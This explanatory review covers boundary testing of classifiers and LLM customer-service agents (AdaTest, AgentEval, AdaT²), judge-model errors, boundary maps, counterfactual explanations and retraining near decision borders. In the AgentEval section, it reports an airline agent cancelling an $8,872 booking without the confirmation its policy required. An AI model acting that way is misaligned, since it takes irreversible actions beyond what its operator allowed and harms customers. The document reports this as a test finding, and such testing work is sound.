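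2. Have the language model write 25 to 150 similar tests.
3. Run the classifier on all of them and sort them by how badly they fail, for instance by the score for the forbidden class.
4. Show the top few to a person, who rejects invalid tests and adds the rest to the topic.

The user is the test oracle. When the language model suggested that "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, the user rejected the test because the expectation was wrong.

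The accepted tests gradually move the search across the decision boundary. In one session, "This is not good" scored 0 for "positive". A sentence saying the user didn't think the pizza was any good scored 0.28, a similar complaint about Thai escargot scored 0.6, and one about eggs scored 0.94. With three classes, 0.28 can't be the highest score and 0.6 must be, so the classifier's prediction changed to "positive" between the pizza and escargot sentences.

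Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with a background in machine learning to test a sentiment classifier and a text completion model. The testers found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool in which people write the tests, partly from templates. Another 24 people, with no technical background, looked for harmless political statements that a content filter scored as toxic. They found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they wrote the statements themselves. Practice may have helped, because they always used AdaTest second, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it explains at most a factor of 2.5.

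Repairing a classifier can move its decision boundary too far the other way. One classifier labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After training on those statements to fix the error, it also labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. Another round of AdaTest found such mistakes, and further training corrected them.

AdaTest looks for failures and doesn't try to reduce the differences between two inputs. The pizza and escargot sentences differ in several words, and any of them could have caused the change in output. The tester would have to change the words back one by one to find out which did.

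### Rules as boundaries

A conversational agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to change a flight booking. Its operator sets a policy, such as "ask for confirmation before cancelling". Each condition in the policy divides requests into two groups that the agent must handle differently. Researchers who test agents call this division a boundary and the two groups its sides.

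A policy boundary marks where an agent's behaviour should change, whereas a decision boundary marks where it does change. A faulty agent may therefore behave the same way on both sides of a policy boundary. Which side of the boundary a message falls on can also depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. For example, "Yes, go ahead" permits a cancellation after the agent has asked for confirmation, but not before. Two identical messages can therefore fall on different sides, even though the distance between them is zero.

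*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentEval, which looks for such boundaries using only the chat. A language model plays the customer in 12 to 16 exploratory conversations, then labels each of the agent's replies with an activity, such as "request confirmation". AgentEval links activities that followed each other to form a graph of the agent's workflow. For each activity, a language model writes tests that replay the steps leading to it, if necessary, and then disturb the conversation near that point. The model also serves as the judge, which reads each finished conversation and returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive".

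AgentEval tested four simulated customer service agents from the τ³-bench benchmark, for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank. With at most 50 boundary tests per agent, it covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct boundaries. When the language model saw a summary of the graph but didn't have to target its activities one by one, the tests covered 2.0 to 7.0 fewer boundaries. The standard deviation between repetitions was about 3 to 7, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance. In one test, the user asked to cancel a flight and withdrew the request in the next message, but the airline agent had already cancelled the $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation.

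### AdaT²: statements and transformations

One activity in AgentEval's graph can involve several rules, and the graph doesn't record what the agent should do in each case, so the language model that writes the test has to guess. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that 22% to 36% of AgentEval's tests were valid but required behaviour that the agent's instructions, tools and documents didn't define. Most of these tests checked general habits of conversation, such as asking for a missing value.

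Their newer tool, AdaT², published in October 2026, starts instead from statements, which are sentences that each describe one condition and what the agent should do when it holds. A language model extracts these from the agent's replies in 24 exploratory conversations, since agents often explain their rules when they refuse something. For example, the airline agent explains that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. AdaT² stores each statement with the reply it came from, and a further check removes any that the reply doesn't support.

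This procedure assumes that the agent usually follows its policy. If the agent misstates a rule during the exploratory conversations, that mistake becomes the expected answer in the tests. The tests therefore check whether the agent is consistent with its earlier replies, which makes them best suited to detecting whether an update has broken something.

Each statement can lead to a plain test, which checks the side of the boundary that the statement describes, and a transformed test, which also uses an instruction from a fixed list of 91, such as "omit one required input". Suppose a bank's agent may raise a customer's daily cash limit only after the customer has correctly given two of four personal details. In the plain test, the user gives a date of birth and a telephone number, and the agent may raise the limit. In the transformed test, the user omits one of them, which moves the request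 to the other side of the boundary, where the agent must first ask for a second detail. An instruction to repeat the request could reach a different boundary, because the bank allows only one increase in 24 hours.

Not every instruction applies to every statement; "Set a numeric input to zero", for example, doesn't fit the rule about cabin classes. When an instruction moves a request across a boundary, the language model searches the exploratory conversations for a reply that states the expected behaviour there, but AdaT² doesn't check whether the model found the right reply.

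### Learning which instructions pay off

In the retail domain, 126 statements and 91 instructions form 11,466 pairs, but a run may try only 400. AdaT² picks the statement of each pair by novelty, so that the tests don't keep returning to the same rule. The novelty of a statement h is

v(h) = 1 − max cos(e_h, e_h′),

where e_h is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of h, and the maximum covers all statements h′ that already have a transformed test. If the most similar of these has a cosine of 0.9 with h, the novelty of h is 0.1.

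Choosing the instruction is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown chances of winning and learns about a machine only by playing it. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may miss a better one, but playing them all equally wastes money on the bad ones.

Suppose a tester has made 22 attempts with three instructions and counts an attempt as a success if it produced a useful test:

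| Instruction | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit one required input | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.81 |
| Withdraw the request | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.88 |
| Set a number to zero | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.38 |

The last column uses a rule called Bayes-UCB. The example starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, then updates their probabilities for each instruction using the results so far. The column gives an upper bound for the true success rate. The true rate is below this bound with probability 1 − 1/(i + 1) at attempt i, or about 96% at attempt 23. "Withdraw the request" has a lower success rate than "omit one required input", but it has been tried only twice, which leaves much more room for its true rate to be high, so the tester tries it next. If that attempt fails, its bound drops to 0.77 and the tester returns to omitting an input.

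AdaT² keeps two such estimates for each instruction k. One, θ, is the chance that the instruction applies to a statement. The other, μ, is the average reward of the resulting tests, where a test earns 1 for "pass", 0.5 for "inconclusive" and 0 for "fail". AdaT² chooses the instruction with the highest score

q(θ) · q(μ) · γ^m,

where q is the optimistic estimate, m is the number of earlier attempts with that instruction and γ = 0.5 is a penalty for reuse. For example, an instruction with estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 and one earlier attempt scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Taken literally, this penalty would cut a score to 1/65,536 after 16 attempts. But the most frequent instruction took about a third of all attempts in the airline domain, or roughly 17 of 52. The count probably restarts during a run, since AdaT² works through the statements in blocks.

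Lin and colleagues reward tests that the agent passes because a "fail" can come from a badly written test or a mistake by the judge as well as from a fault in the agent. If faults are rare, a pass is the better sign of a valid test. However, an instruction loses reward whenever it exposes a real fault.

The bandit rule reduced the number of attempts, mostly through its initial estimates of which instructions usually apply. In the airline domain, AdaT² needed an average of 52.0 attempts to write 50 transformed tests, compared with 74.7 when it picked pairs at random. A version that never updated the initial estimates needed 54.7. In the retail domain, that version needed 51.8 attempts and the full method needed 52.8. Updating the estimates may have improved the tests themselves, since the share of valid tests in the airline domain was 8 percentage points lower without updates, but each version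 had only three runs.

### What AdaT² found

Lin and colleagues compared AdaT² with their own new version of AgentEval on the four agents from τ³-bench, using the same exploratory conversations. A separate model, the auditor, read the agents' instructions, code and documents. It counted a boundary test as valid if its expectations followed from these materials or from general knowledge of the domain, and as explicitly valid if they followed from the materials alone:

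| Domain | Tool | Tests | Valid | Explicitly valid | Explicit boundaries | Sides covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | AdaT² | 300 | 88.3% | 83.3% | 75 | 88 |
| | AgentEval | 90 | 82.2% | 55.6% | 71 | 78 |
| Banking | AdaT² | 300 | 84.7% | 81.7% | 147 | 158 |
| | AgentEval | 91 | 90.1% | 68.1% | 82 | 101 |
| Retail | AdaT² | 276 | 84.1% | 77.2% | 71 | 86 |
| | AgentEval | 83 | 90.4% | 66.3% | 70 | 77 |
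| Telecom | AdaT² | 300 | 74.3% | 62.7% | 77 | 84 |
| | AgentEval | 86 | 83.7% | 47.7% | 64 | 65 |

AdaT² had a higher share of explicitly valid tests than AgentEval in every domain, but AgentEval had a higher share of valid tests overall in banking, retail and telecom. AdaT² also ran more than three times as many tests as AgentEval, but found only four more boundaries in the airline domain and one more in retail.

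The transformed tests covered 13 explicit boundaries in the airline domain, 46 in banking, 25 in retail and 18 in telecom that the plain tests missed. They also accounted for 10 of the 12 test runs in which a human expert confirmed a fault in the original agents.

The evidence for using statements is weaker. Lin and colleagues also had a language model write boundary tests directly from the exploratory conversations, without statements or a graph. For equal numbers of tests, these covered at least as many explicit boundaries as AdaT²'s plain tests. But the language model ran out of things to test after 83 to 126 tests, whereas AdaT² could continue by drawing on its statements and instructions.

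To measure fault detection, Lin and colleagues made eight faulty copies each of the airline and retail agents, reversing or changing one passage of the policy in each copy. AdaT² detected all eight airline faults and four retail faults, AgentEval detected five and two, and the directly written tests detected six and one. AgentEval missed three airline faults mainly because it had few tests near the changed rules. It had 0, 3 and 1 such tests for the three faults, while AdaT² had 7, 13 and 13. Much of AdaT²'s advantage may therefore come from having more tests. Each tool also had only one set of tests per domain, so a difference of two or three faults is weak evidence.

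### Two sides, but no measured gap

AdaT² and AgentEval don't bring tests on opposite sides of a boundary within a chosen distance of each other, as a search for boundary pairs does. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its agent wrongly accepts them for 45. The agent would pass tests with returns after 10 and 60 days, so these tests would miss the error even though they cover both sides of the rule.

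Halving could find this fault. The tester would vary only the number of days in the conversation. Six more steps would narrow the gap from 50 days to a single day, though each step may need several runs because the agent's replies vary. This works only for numeric conditions, and not for one such as whether a customer has confirmed a cancellation, which has no intermediate values to test.

Most explicit boundaries are still not even tested on both sides. In every domain, each of the two tools covered both sides of fewer than a quarter of its explicit boundaries. In the airline domain, AdaT² did so for 13 of 75. If all the tests for a rule come from the side where the agent should refuse, an agent that refuses everyone passes them.

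### Errors by the judging model

A judge that reads only the conversation can miss faults or report false ones. Lin and colleagues measured how many it misses by editing one reply in each of 89 conversations that AgentEval had correctly passed, to make the agent state a wrong value or skip a required step. The judge detected an average of 74.3 of the 89 faults, missing about one in six, although all were visible in the text.

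Faults inside the agent's tools were harder to detect. The tests exposed an average of 28.0 of 32 agents with a changed policy, but only 17.0 of 29 agents with a faulty tool. Sometimes the agent worked out the correct value from the context despite the faulty tool, or noticed the problem and passed the customer to a person. A judge cannot tell from the conversation that a tool silently refunded the wrong amount if the agent reported the right one.

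False alarms matter because real faults are rare. In AgentEval's banking tests, the judge wrongly failed about 7% of the runs where the agent behaved correctly. That is two or three false alarms in a set of 50 tests, about as many as the 2.4 faults that people confirmed. Across all domains and repetitions, the auditor attributed 81 failed boundary tests to the agents, but manual checks confirmed only 43 of them.

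AdaT² had fewer false alarms, at most 0.5% in any domain, but more of its runs were inconclusive (9% to 22%, compared with 4% to 15% for AgentEval). The same language model extracted the statements, wrote the tests and judged the results, so an error in interpreting a rule during extraction could also affect the final judgment.

The share of tests judged valid also depends on the choice of auditor. On 60 airline tests, the auditor agreed with a human expert in 85% of cases, while two models from other companies agreed in only 65% and 67%. The comparison between the tools is more reliable than the percentages, because the same auditor judged the tests from both.

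A person can correct some of these errors by reading the failed tests. AdaT² and AgentEval together had only 33 valid tests with a "fail" verdict on the original agents, and the expert read them all. Far more tests passed, and the expert read only 30 of the 310 passed tests in the airline domain, so a fault that the judge overlooked would probably have gone unnoticed.

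## What a boundary map tells about a model and what it can miss

Zhu and Bayley proposed four uses for a boundary map: comparing models, explaining single decisions, supplying extra training data and drawing pictures of a model's behaviour. They illustrated the first with a figure and left the others to future work. Other researchers have since tested some of them.

### Comparing models

Zhu and Bayley's figure shows the borders of a hand-coded classifier next to those of the models trained on the same 5,000 points from it. The models' borders differ from one another and from those of the hand-coded classifier.

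Zhu and Bayley could see where each model went wrong because they had written the original classifier. A bank choosing between two credit models has no correct border to check them against, but it can compare the models with each other. This can be useful because several models often perform about equally well, as He and Shaposhnik note in *Visualizing the Implicit Model Selection Tradeoff*. Suppose two models have the same accuracy, and at an income of £40,000 one accepts debts up to £12,050 and the other up to £12,900. The maps would show that the choice of model affects applicants at that income with debts between those limits.

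A tester who has a map of only one model can run the second model on the map's boundary pairs. If the second model also assigns different classes to the two inputs in a pair, it has a border between them too. This takes two queries per pair, but it can't find borders that only the second model has. *VERBA* (2025) leaves the comparison to a language model, which receives a sample and is asked to state the ranges of feature values where two models' borders diverge. The language model can miss differences that the sample doesn't show.

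### A classifier of DNA fragments

Karr, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure of Classifier Boundaries*, mapped a classifier that decides whether a short fragment of DNA comes from an adenovirus, SARS-CoV or SARS-CoV-2. It is a Bayes classifier, which computes how probable the fragment would be in each virus's genome and picks the virus with the highest probability. The calculation uses how often each letter of the genome follows the two letters before it. Karr and colleagues simulated 5,869 fragments, called reads, so they knew which virus each one came from. The classifier identified the correct virus for 81.55% of the reads.

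A read has 101 letters, each A, C, G, T or N (for a letter the sequencing machine couldn't identify). Two reads are neighbours if they differ in exactly one letter, so every read has 101 × 4 = 404 neighbours. A read is on the border if at least one neighbour belongs to a different class.

Karr and colleagues explored the border in three ways. First, they took two reads of different classes and turned one into the other by replacing the differing letters from left to right. The class must change at least once on the way, and the reads just before and after the change are both border points. They did this from 25 reads to every read of another class. Second, they ran 300 random walks of 2,000 steps, 100 from each class, moving to a neighbour at each step. Third, they started on the border and moved only to border points not yet visited.

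| Method | Classifier runs | Border points found | Points per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths between reads | 7,425,274 | 1,242,162 | 16.7 |
| Random walks | 600,300 | 35,352 | 5.9 |
| Crawling along the border | 8,146,256 | 20,164 | 0.2 |

A summary table in the paper gives 34,932 for the random walks, but 35,352 better fits the reported average of 117.77 per walk. Crawling required many classifications because it classified all the neighbours at each step.

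The paths had about 75 steps and crossed the border about six times on average. Halving would have found one crossing per path in about seven queries, but it would have missed the other five. The random walks all crossed the border too, and starting them from known border points made no difference. But a walk of 2,000 steps changes each letter of the original read about 20 times, so most of the sequences it visits are essentially random.

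The walks also missed many border points because they compared each sequence only with the one before it. When Karr and colleagues checked all the neighbours of the 5,869 original reads, they found that 1,791 of the reads (30.5%) were on the border. A border in a continuous space has no thickness, but here a read is on the border if even one of its 404 neighbours has a different class.

The borders between the three classes often cross. Of 100 crawls, 58 reached all three classes, and 190 of the original reads had neighbours in both other classes. Karr and colleagues tried nearly 100 times to connect two border points without leaving the border, and succeeded every time. This suggests that the border near the original reads is one connected piece, though no one could check all 5¹⁰¹ possible sequences.

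### Finding uncertain decisions

The map was most useful for finding decisions that were likely to be wrong:

| Classes among a read and its neighbours | Reads | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One (not on the border) | 4,078 | 9.4% |
| Two | 1,601 | 37.4% |
| Three | 190 | 53.2% |

The border contained 64.66% of the wrong decisions and 22.81% of the right ones. A laboratory would catch 65% of the errors by rechecking every border read, or 31% of all reads.

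Karr and colleagues also measured how many of a read's neighbours share its class. This measure separated right from wrong decisions about as well as the classifier's own probabilities did, so it adds little for a model with reliable class scores, but it also works for a model that returns only hard labels. Checking all 404 neighbours of every read requires many classifier runs, but a random sample of 20 estimated the measure to within about 5%.

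The method fails on inputs unlike the training data. Karr and colleagues ran the classifier on DNA reads from the bacterium *E. coli*, which belongs to none of the three classes, so every answer was wrong. The classifier labelled about 93% of these reads as adenovirus, and only about 12% of the reads were on the border. A read can be far from any border only because the classifier gives every nearby read the same label.

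They also compared four types of classifier on the original reads:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Reads on the border |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 81.55% | 30.5% |
| Decision tree | 80.75% | 76.4% |
| Random forest | 100% | 37.0% |
| Neural network | 76.57% | 36.7% |

The Bayes classifier and the decision tree are almost equally accurate, but a single misread letter can change the tree's answer for more than twice as many reads as the Bayes classifier's. This is better evidence for comparing models by their boundaries than Zhu and Bayley's figure, because it measures a difference that doesn't show up in the accuracies. The accuracies are for data the models had already seen, so the random forest's 100% is weak evidence of how well it would classify new reads.

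### Explaining a decision

Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £12,500. The boundary map contains two accepted inputs nearby, one with the same income and a debt of £12,000, and the other with the same debt and an income of £42,000. The first is nearer, so the bank can tell the applicant, "With £500 less debt, you would have been accepted." This is called a counterfactual explanation. It is certainly true of the model, because the tester has run the model on that input.

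The explanation the applicant gets depends on the distance function. If the bank divides each difference by the typical spread of the feature, say £20,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, the distances become 0.125 for the lower debt and 0.1 for the higher income, so the explanation is "With £2,000 more income, you would have been accepted."

In *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, Sin and Toutounchian (2025) built a tool that explains decisions this way. It draws random pairs of correctly classified examples from different classes and halves the distance between them to find border points. It then removes the points that break the user's constraints, such as a rule that a person's age can't go down, and returns the nearest one left. With 50 features, the tool found about 690,000 border points in 6.2 seconds on a graphics processor.

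They compared it with two existing tools. DiCE's black-box methods look for inputs of the other class without locating the border, while Alibi uses the model's gradients. These are the average distances between a person and the explanation, without constraints:

| Data and model | Border points | Best DiCE method | Alibi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features, support vector machine | 3.299 | 4.966 | – |
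| 2 features, neural network | 1.532 | – | 1.513 |
| 20 features, logistic regression | 5.404 | 10.163 | – |
| 20 features, neural network | 2.195 | – | 0.890 |

The comparison with DiCE seems biased towards the new tool, because it measures the tool's single nearest border point against an average over 5 to 100 DiCE explanations. The comparison with Alibi shows a weakness in the map, whose nearest border point with 20 features was about two and a half times as far away as the point Alibi found. Sin and Toutounchian attribute this to the border points being too sparse. A tester could start a search such as HopSkipJump from the nearest one to find a closer point.

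Constraints make the sparseness worse. Each border point is a mixture of two people, so it rarely matches a third person's sex, job and marital status. When no border point fits, the tool changes only the continuous features, by up to 20% each, to bring the person closer to the border. The resulting advice may not change the decision. On census and heart disease data, the tool came closer to the border than DiCE and Alibi did, but it was minimising that distance.

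Sin and Toutounchian hope to use such explanations to plan medical treatment. But a border point shows only how to change the model's prediction. A model might predict no heart disease if a patient's recorded maximum heart rate were higher, but raising that rate won't necessarily make the patient healthier.

The explanation can also change when the model is retrained. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026), changing only the random starting values for training moved the border and changed the explanations. The study also found that a model's accuracy predicted little about its counterfactual explanations. The distance to the border predicted much more, and adding the amount of nearby data from the target class improved the prediction further.

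### When feature attributions are unreliable

Feature attribution, another kind of explanation, gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one output, as SHAP values do. In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024) describe two patients with similar cholesterol levels and sodium intakes who receive the same diagnosis. The decision boundary near them is so winding that cholesterol is the most important feature for one patient and sodium for the other. A doctor who sees only one of these explanations could easily misapply it to the other patient.

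Their method, GPEC, uses a sample of border points to estimate how far an explanation carries over to similar inputs. It first estimates the distance between border points along the border. The similarity of two border points m and m′ is

exp(−λ · d(m, m′)),

where d is that distance and λ is a setting. With λ = 1, two points on a straight border at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.37. If the border between them winds so much that it is 3 long, the similarity drops to 0.05. To compare two patients, GPEC averages this similarity over the border points, giving the most weight to those close to each patient.

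A Gaussian process then uses these similarities to predict the attributions for a new input from those already computed. Its uncertainty is high if few explained inputs are nearby or if the decision boundary in that area is winding. Hill and colleagues can also add the attribution method's own random error to this uncertainty.

One test of GPEC used models trained with increasing penalties for complexity, which should give simpler decision boundaries. On a German credit dataset, the average uncertainty fell from 2.665 without a penalty to 0.250 with the strongest one. On census data it fell from 1.573 to 1.158, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it hardly changed. Two older uncertainty measures, which ignore the boundary, stayed almost flat on the census data.

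So border samples can be used to measure this kind of uncertainty. But the test mainly confirms that GPEC responds to winding borders, as its formula was designed to do. It doesn't show that people make better decisions when they see the uncertainty. The estimate can also be too low if the border sample misses a winding stretch, and Hill and colleagues list the quality of the sample as a limitation.

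### Retraining on inputs near the border

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) uses logistic regression, a simple classifier with a straight border, to explain why training examples near the border should be especially useful. If the model gives an example the probability y of belonging to a class, the example helps to fix the border's position in proportion to y(1 − y). This is 0.25 on the border, where y = 0.5, but only about 0.01 where y = 0.99. The textbook adds that a training set also needs examples from the whole range of the features.

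Zhu and Bayley suggest using border points from rare classes as extra training data. These points need correct labels, which a boundary search doesn't provide. If they keep the model's labels, retraining will tend to reinforce the existing border, including its mistakes.

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, tested retraining on images that they had moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the way towards another class in a latent space. They added 1,000 of these images to the training data and trained each model for ten more rounds. A control used the same number of randomly chosen ordinary images:

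| Dataset | Accuracy before | Control | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.12% | 98.21% | 98.43% | 99.28% | 99.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.24% | 85.72% | 86.29% | 87.46% | 88.02% |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | 75.52% | 75.79% | 75.93% | 76.21% | 76.47% |

The shifted images helped more than ordinary ones on all three datasets. But Duan and colleagues didn't search for the decision boundary, so some of the images were close to it and others well past it.

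*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) targets the decision boundary more directly. It alters image regions so that the scores of the correct class and its closest competitor become nearly equal, then trains the model on the altered images. For one model, accuracy rose by 5.70% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by 18.04% on ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

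The benefit may be smaller when data is already plentiful. *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2025) added one or four counterfactual examples for each training example. This improved a classifier trained on 50 examples but helped one trained on 500 less, because it was already near the best achievable performance. The gain per added example also shrank as more were added.

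*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) applies the idea to language models that judge whether a response meets a criterion. For each training response, a language model writes a second response to the same question that should get the opposite verdict, and a separate auditor checks it. Training on these pairs raised average F1 by 2.5 points. The paper suggests focusing on responses near the judge's decision boundary in later work.

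In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025), retraining on selected adversarial inputs usually raised accuracy on other adversarial inputs but sometimes lowered it. These results don't show how accuracy changed on ordinary data. Overall, the evidence supports retraining on correctly labelled examples close to other classes. None of these experiments took its examples from a boundary map, so Zhu and Bayley's version remains a proposal.

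### The chance of missing a region

Every use of a boundary map depends on what the search found. Suppose a search starts from n random inputs, and a region contains a share p of the inputs from which the tester samples. The chance that at least one start lands in the region is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs in the region | Chance of a hit with 1,000 starts | Starts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
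| 0.1% | 63.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 29,956 |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | about 3 million |

If each random start has probability p of leading to a particular part of the boundary, about 3/p independent starts give a 95% chance of finding that part. A model that classifies an input in a millisecond can classify 3 million inputs in 50 minutes. If each query is a simulation that takes a minute, 30,000 starts take about three weeks at one query per start.

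The share p depends on how the tester samples. Suppose a credit model wrongly refuses applicants with incomes between £29,500 and £30,500 and debts below £500. If the tester draws incomes evenly from £0 to £200,000 and debts from £0 to £50,000, this pocket contains 0.005% of the inputs, and 1,000 starts have only a 5% chance of hitting it. But if 2% of the bank's real applicants are in the pocket, 1,000 applicant records will almost certainly include at least one of them. Real records can't, however, reveal a pocket where nobody has applied yet.

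Hitting the pocket doesn't guarantee that the search will map its border. Repeatedly halving the distance between a refused applicant in the pocket and an accepted one elsewhere finds only one change of class, which may be on a different border. The search can also fail to find any border. One of Zhu and Bayley's strategies, which changes a single feature at a time, found a border in only 4.10% of attempts on the mushroom models. They explain that at least two of a mushroom's features usually have to change before the model's answer does.

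The formula also helps interpret a search that finds no boundary. If 1,000 random inputs all receive the same class, the tester can be 95% confident that the other classes make up less than 0.3% of the population the inputs were drawn from. The search could still have missed the boundary of a region that small.

### Why the usual measures don't reveal a gap

Suppose two credit models give the same output for every input that a search tries, but only the second rejects applicants in a small region that the search never reaches. The search returns the same map for both models, so any score calculated from that map is also the same and can't show that the map is incomplete for the second model.

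Zhu and Bayley found that the number of pairs grew in proportion to the number of searches, with no sign of levelling off as the map filled in. A tester can therefore collect thousands of pairs from the same stretch of border. The distance between the two inputs of a pair shows only how precisely the search located that part of the border.

Label coverage has a similar problem. Duan and colleagues count how many different labels the altered images receive, and say this reflects a method's ability to explore different decision boundaries. On CIFAR-10, their method reached an average of 8.9 labels. But if a classifier has two separate regions for "truck", finding one is enough to count the label. For a credit model with two classes, a single boundary pair gives full coverage.

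Comparing the map's predictions with the model's on new random inputs provides new information. But like the random starts, this check can only reveal a region if at least one input lands in it.

### Two-dimensional pictures of borders

With two features, a tester can colour every point by its class and see the whole border at the chosen resolution. *DeepView* (2019), a method for visualising deep networks, starts from the fact that the whole border can't be shown for a classifier with many features, because any flat picture has to leave something out.

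Suppose a credit model also uses age, and accepts debts up to £12,000 for applicants under 30 and up to £20,000 for everyone else. A tester who fixed the age at 40 and plotted only income and debt would see a sharp line at £20,000 but not the £12,000 limit. If the tester plotted applicants of all ages together, accepted and refused applicants would be mixed between £12,000 and £20,000. The boundary would look blurred, although the model applies a sharp limit to each applicant.

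More elaborate methods try to place similar inputs close together on the page. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017) describes how these methods stretch some distances and compress others, and can place two separate groups on top of each other as "false neighbours". Two inputs of different classes can then look like a boundary pair although they have little in common. The tester should check their distance in the original features before treating them as a boundary pair.

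*UnProjection* (2021) generates an input for each point on a two-dimensional map, runs several classifiers on it and colours the point by how far they agree. The examples include images of 1s and 7s, and of handbags and shirts. Users can select a point in a pale area, where the classifiers disagree, and see the input generated for it. The colours show the classifiers' real outputs, but the generated inputs form only a two-dimensional surface within the space of all images, and the classifiers may behave quite differently elsewhere.

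### The objection that a border is not a fault

Dobslaw and Feldt argue that a boundary map helps people judge where a classifier's border actually is and compare it with what they expected, so that they can concentrate further testing and training on the parts that look wrong. The map doesn't find faults by itself, because even a flawless classifier has borders.

A boundary map works well for finding a border in the wrong place. Suppose the bank's policy allows debts up to £15,000 at an income of £40,000, but the model's limit is £12,050. The model wrongly rejects an applicant with a debt of £14,000, who is almost £2,000 from its border. A loan officer can find the fault without seeing that applicant, because the boundary pair at £12,000 and £12,100 shows that the limit is too low.

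A boundary map is less useful when people don't know where the boundary should be, as with many DNA reads, or when the model has no boundary where there should be one. The virus classifier labelled almost all the *E. coli* reads as adenovirus, so there was often no boundary pair nearby to examine. Testing the classifier on a few reads known to come from *E. coli* would reveal this error immediately.
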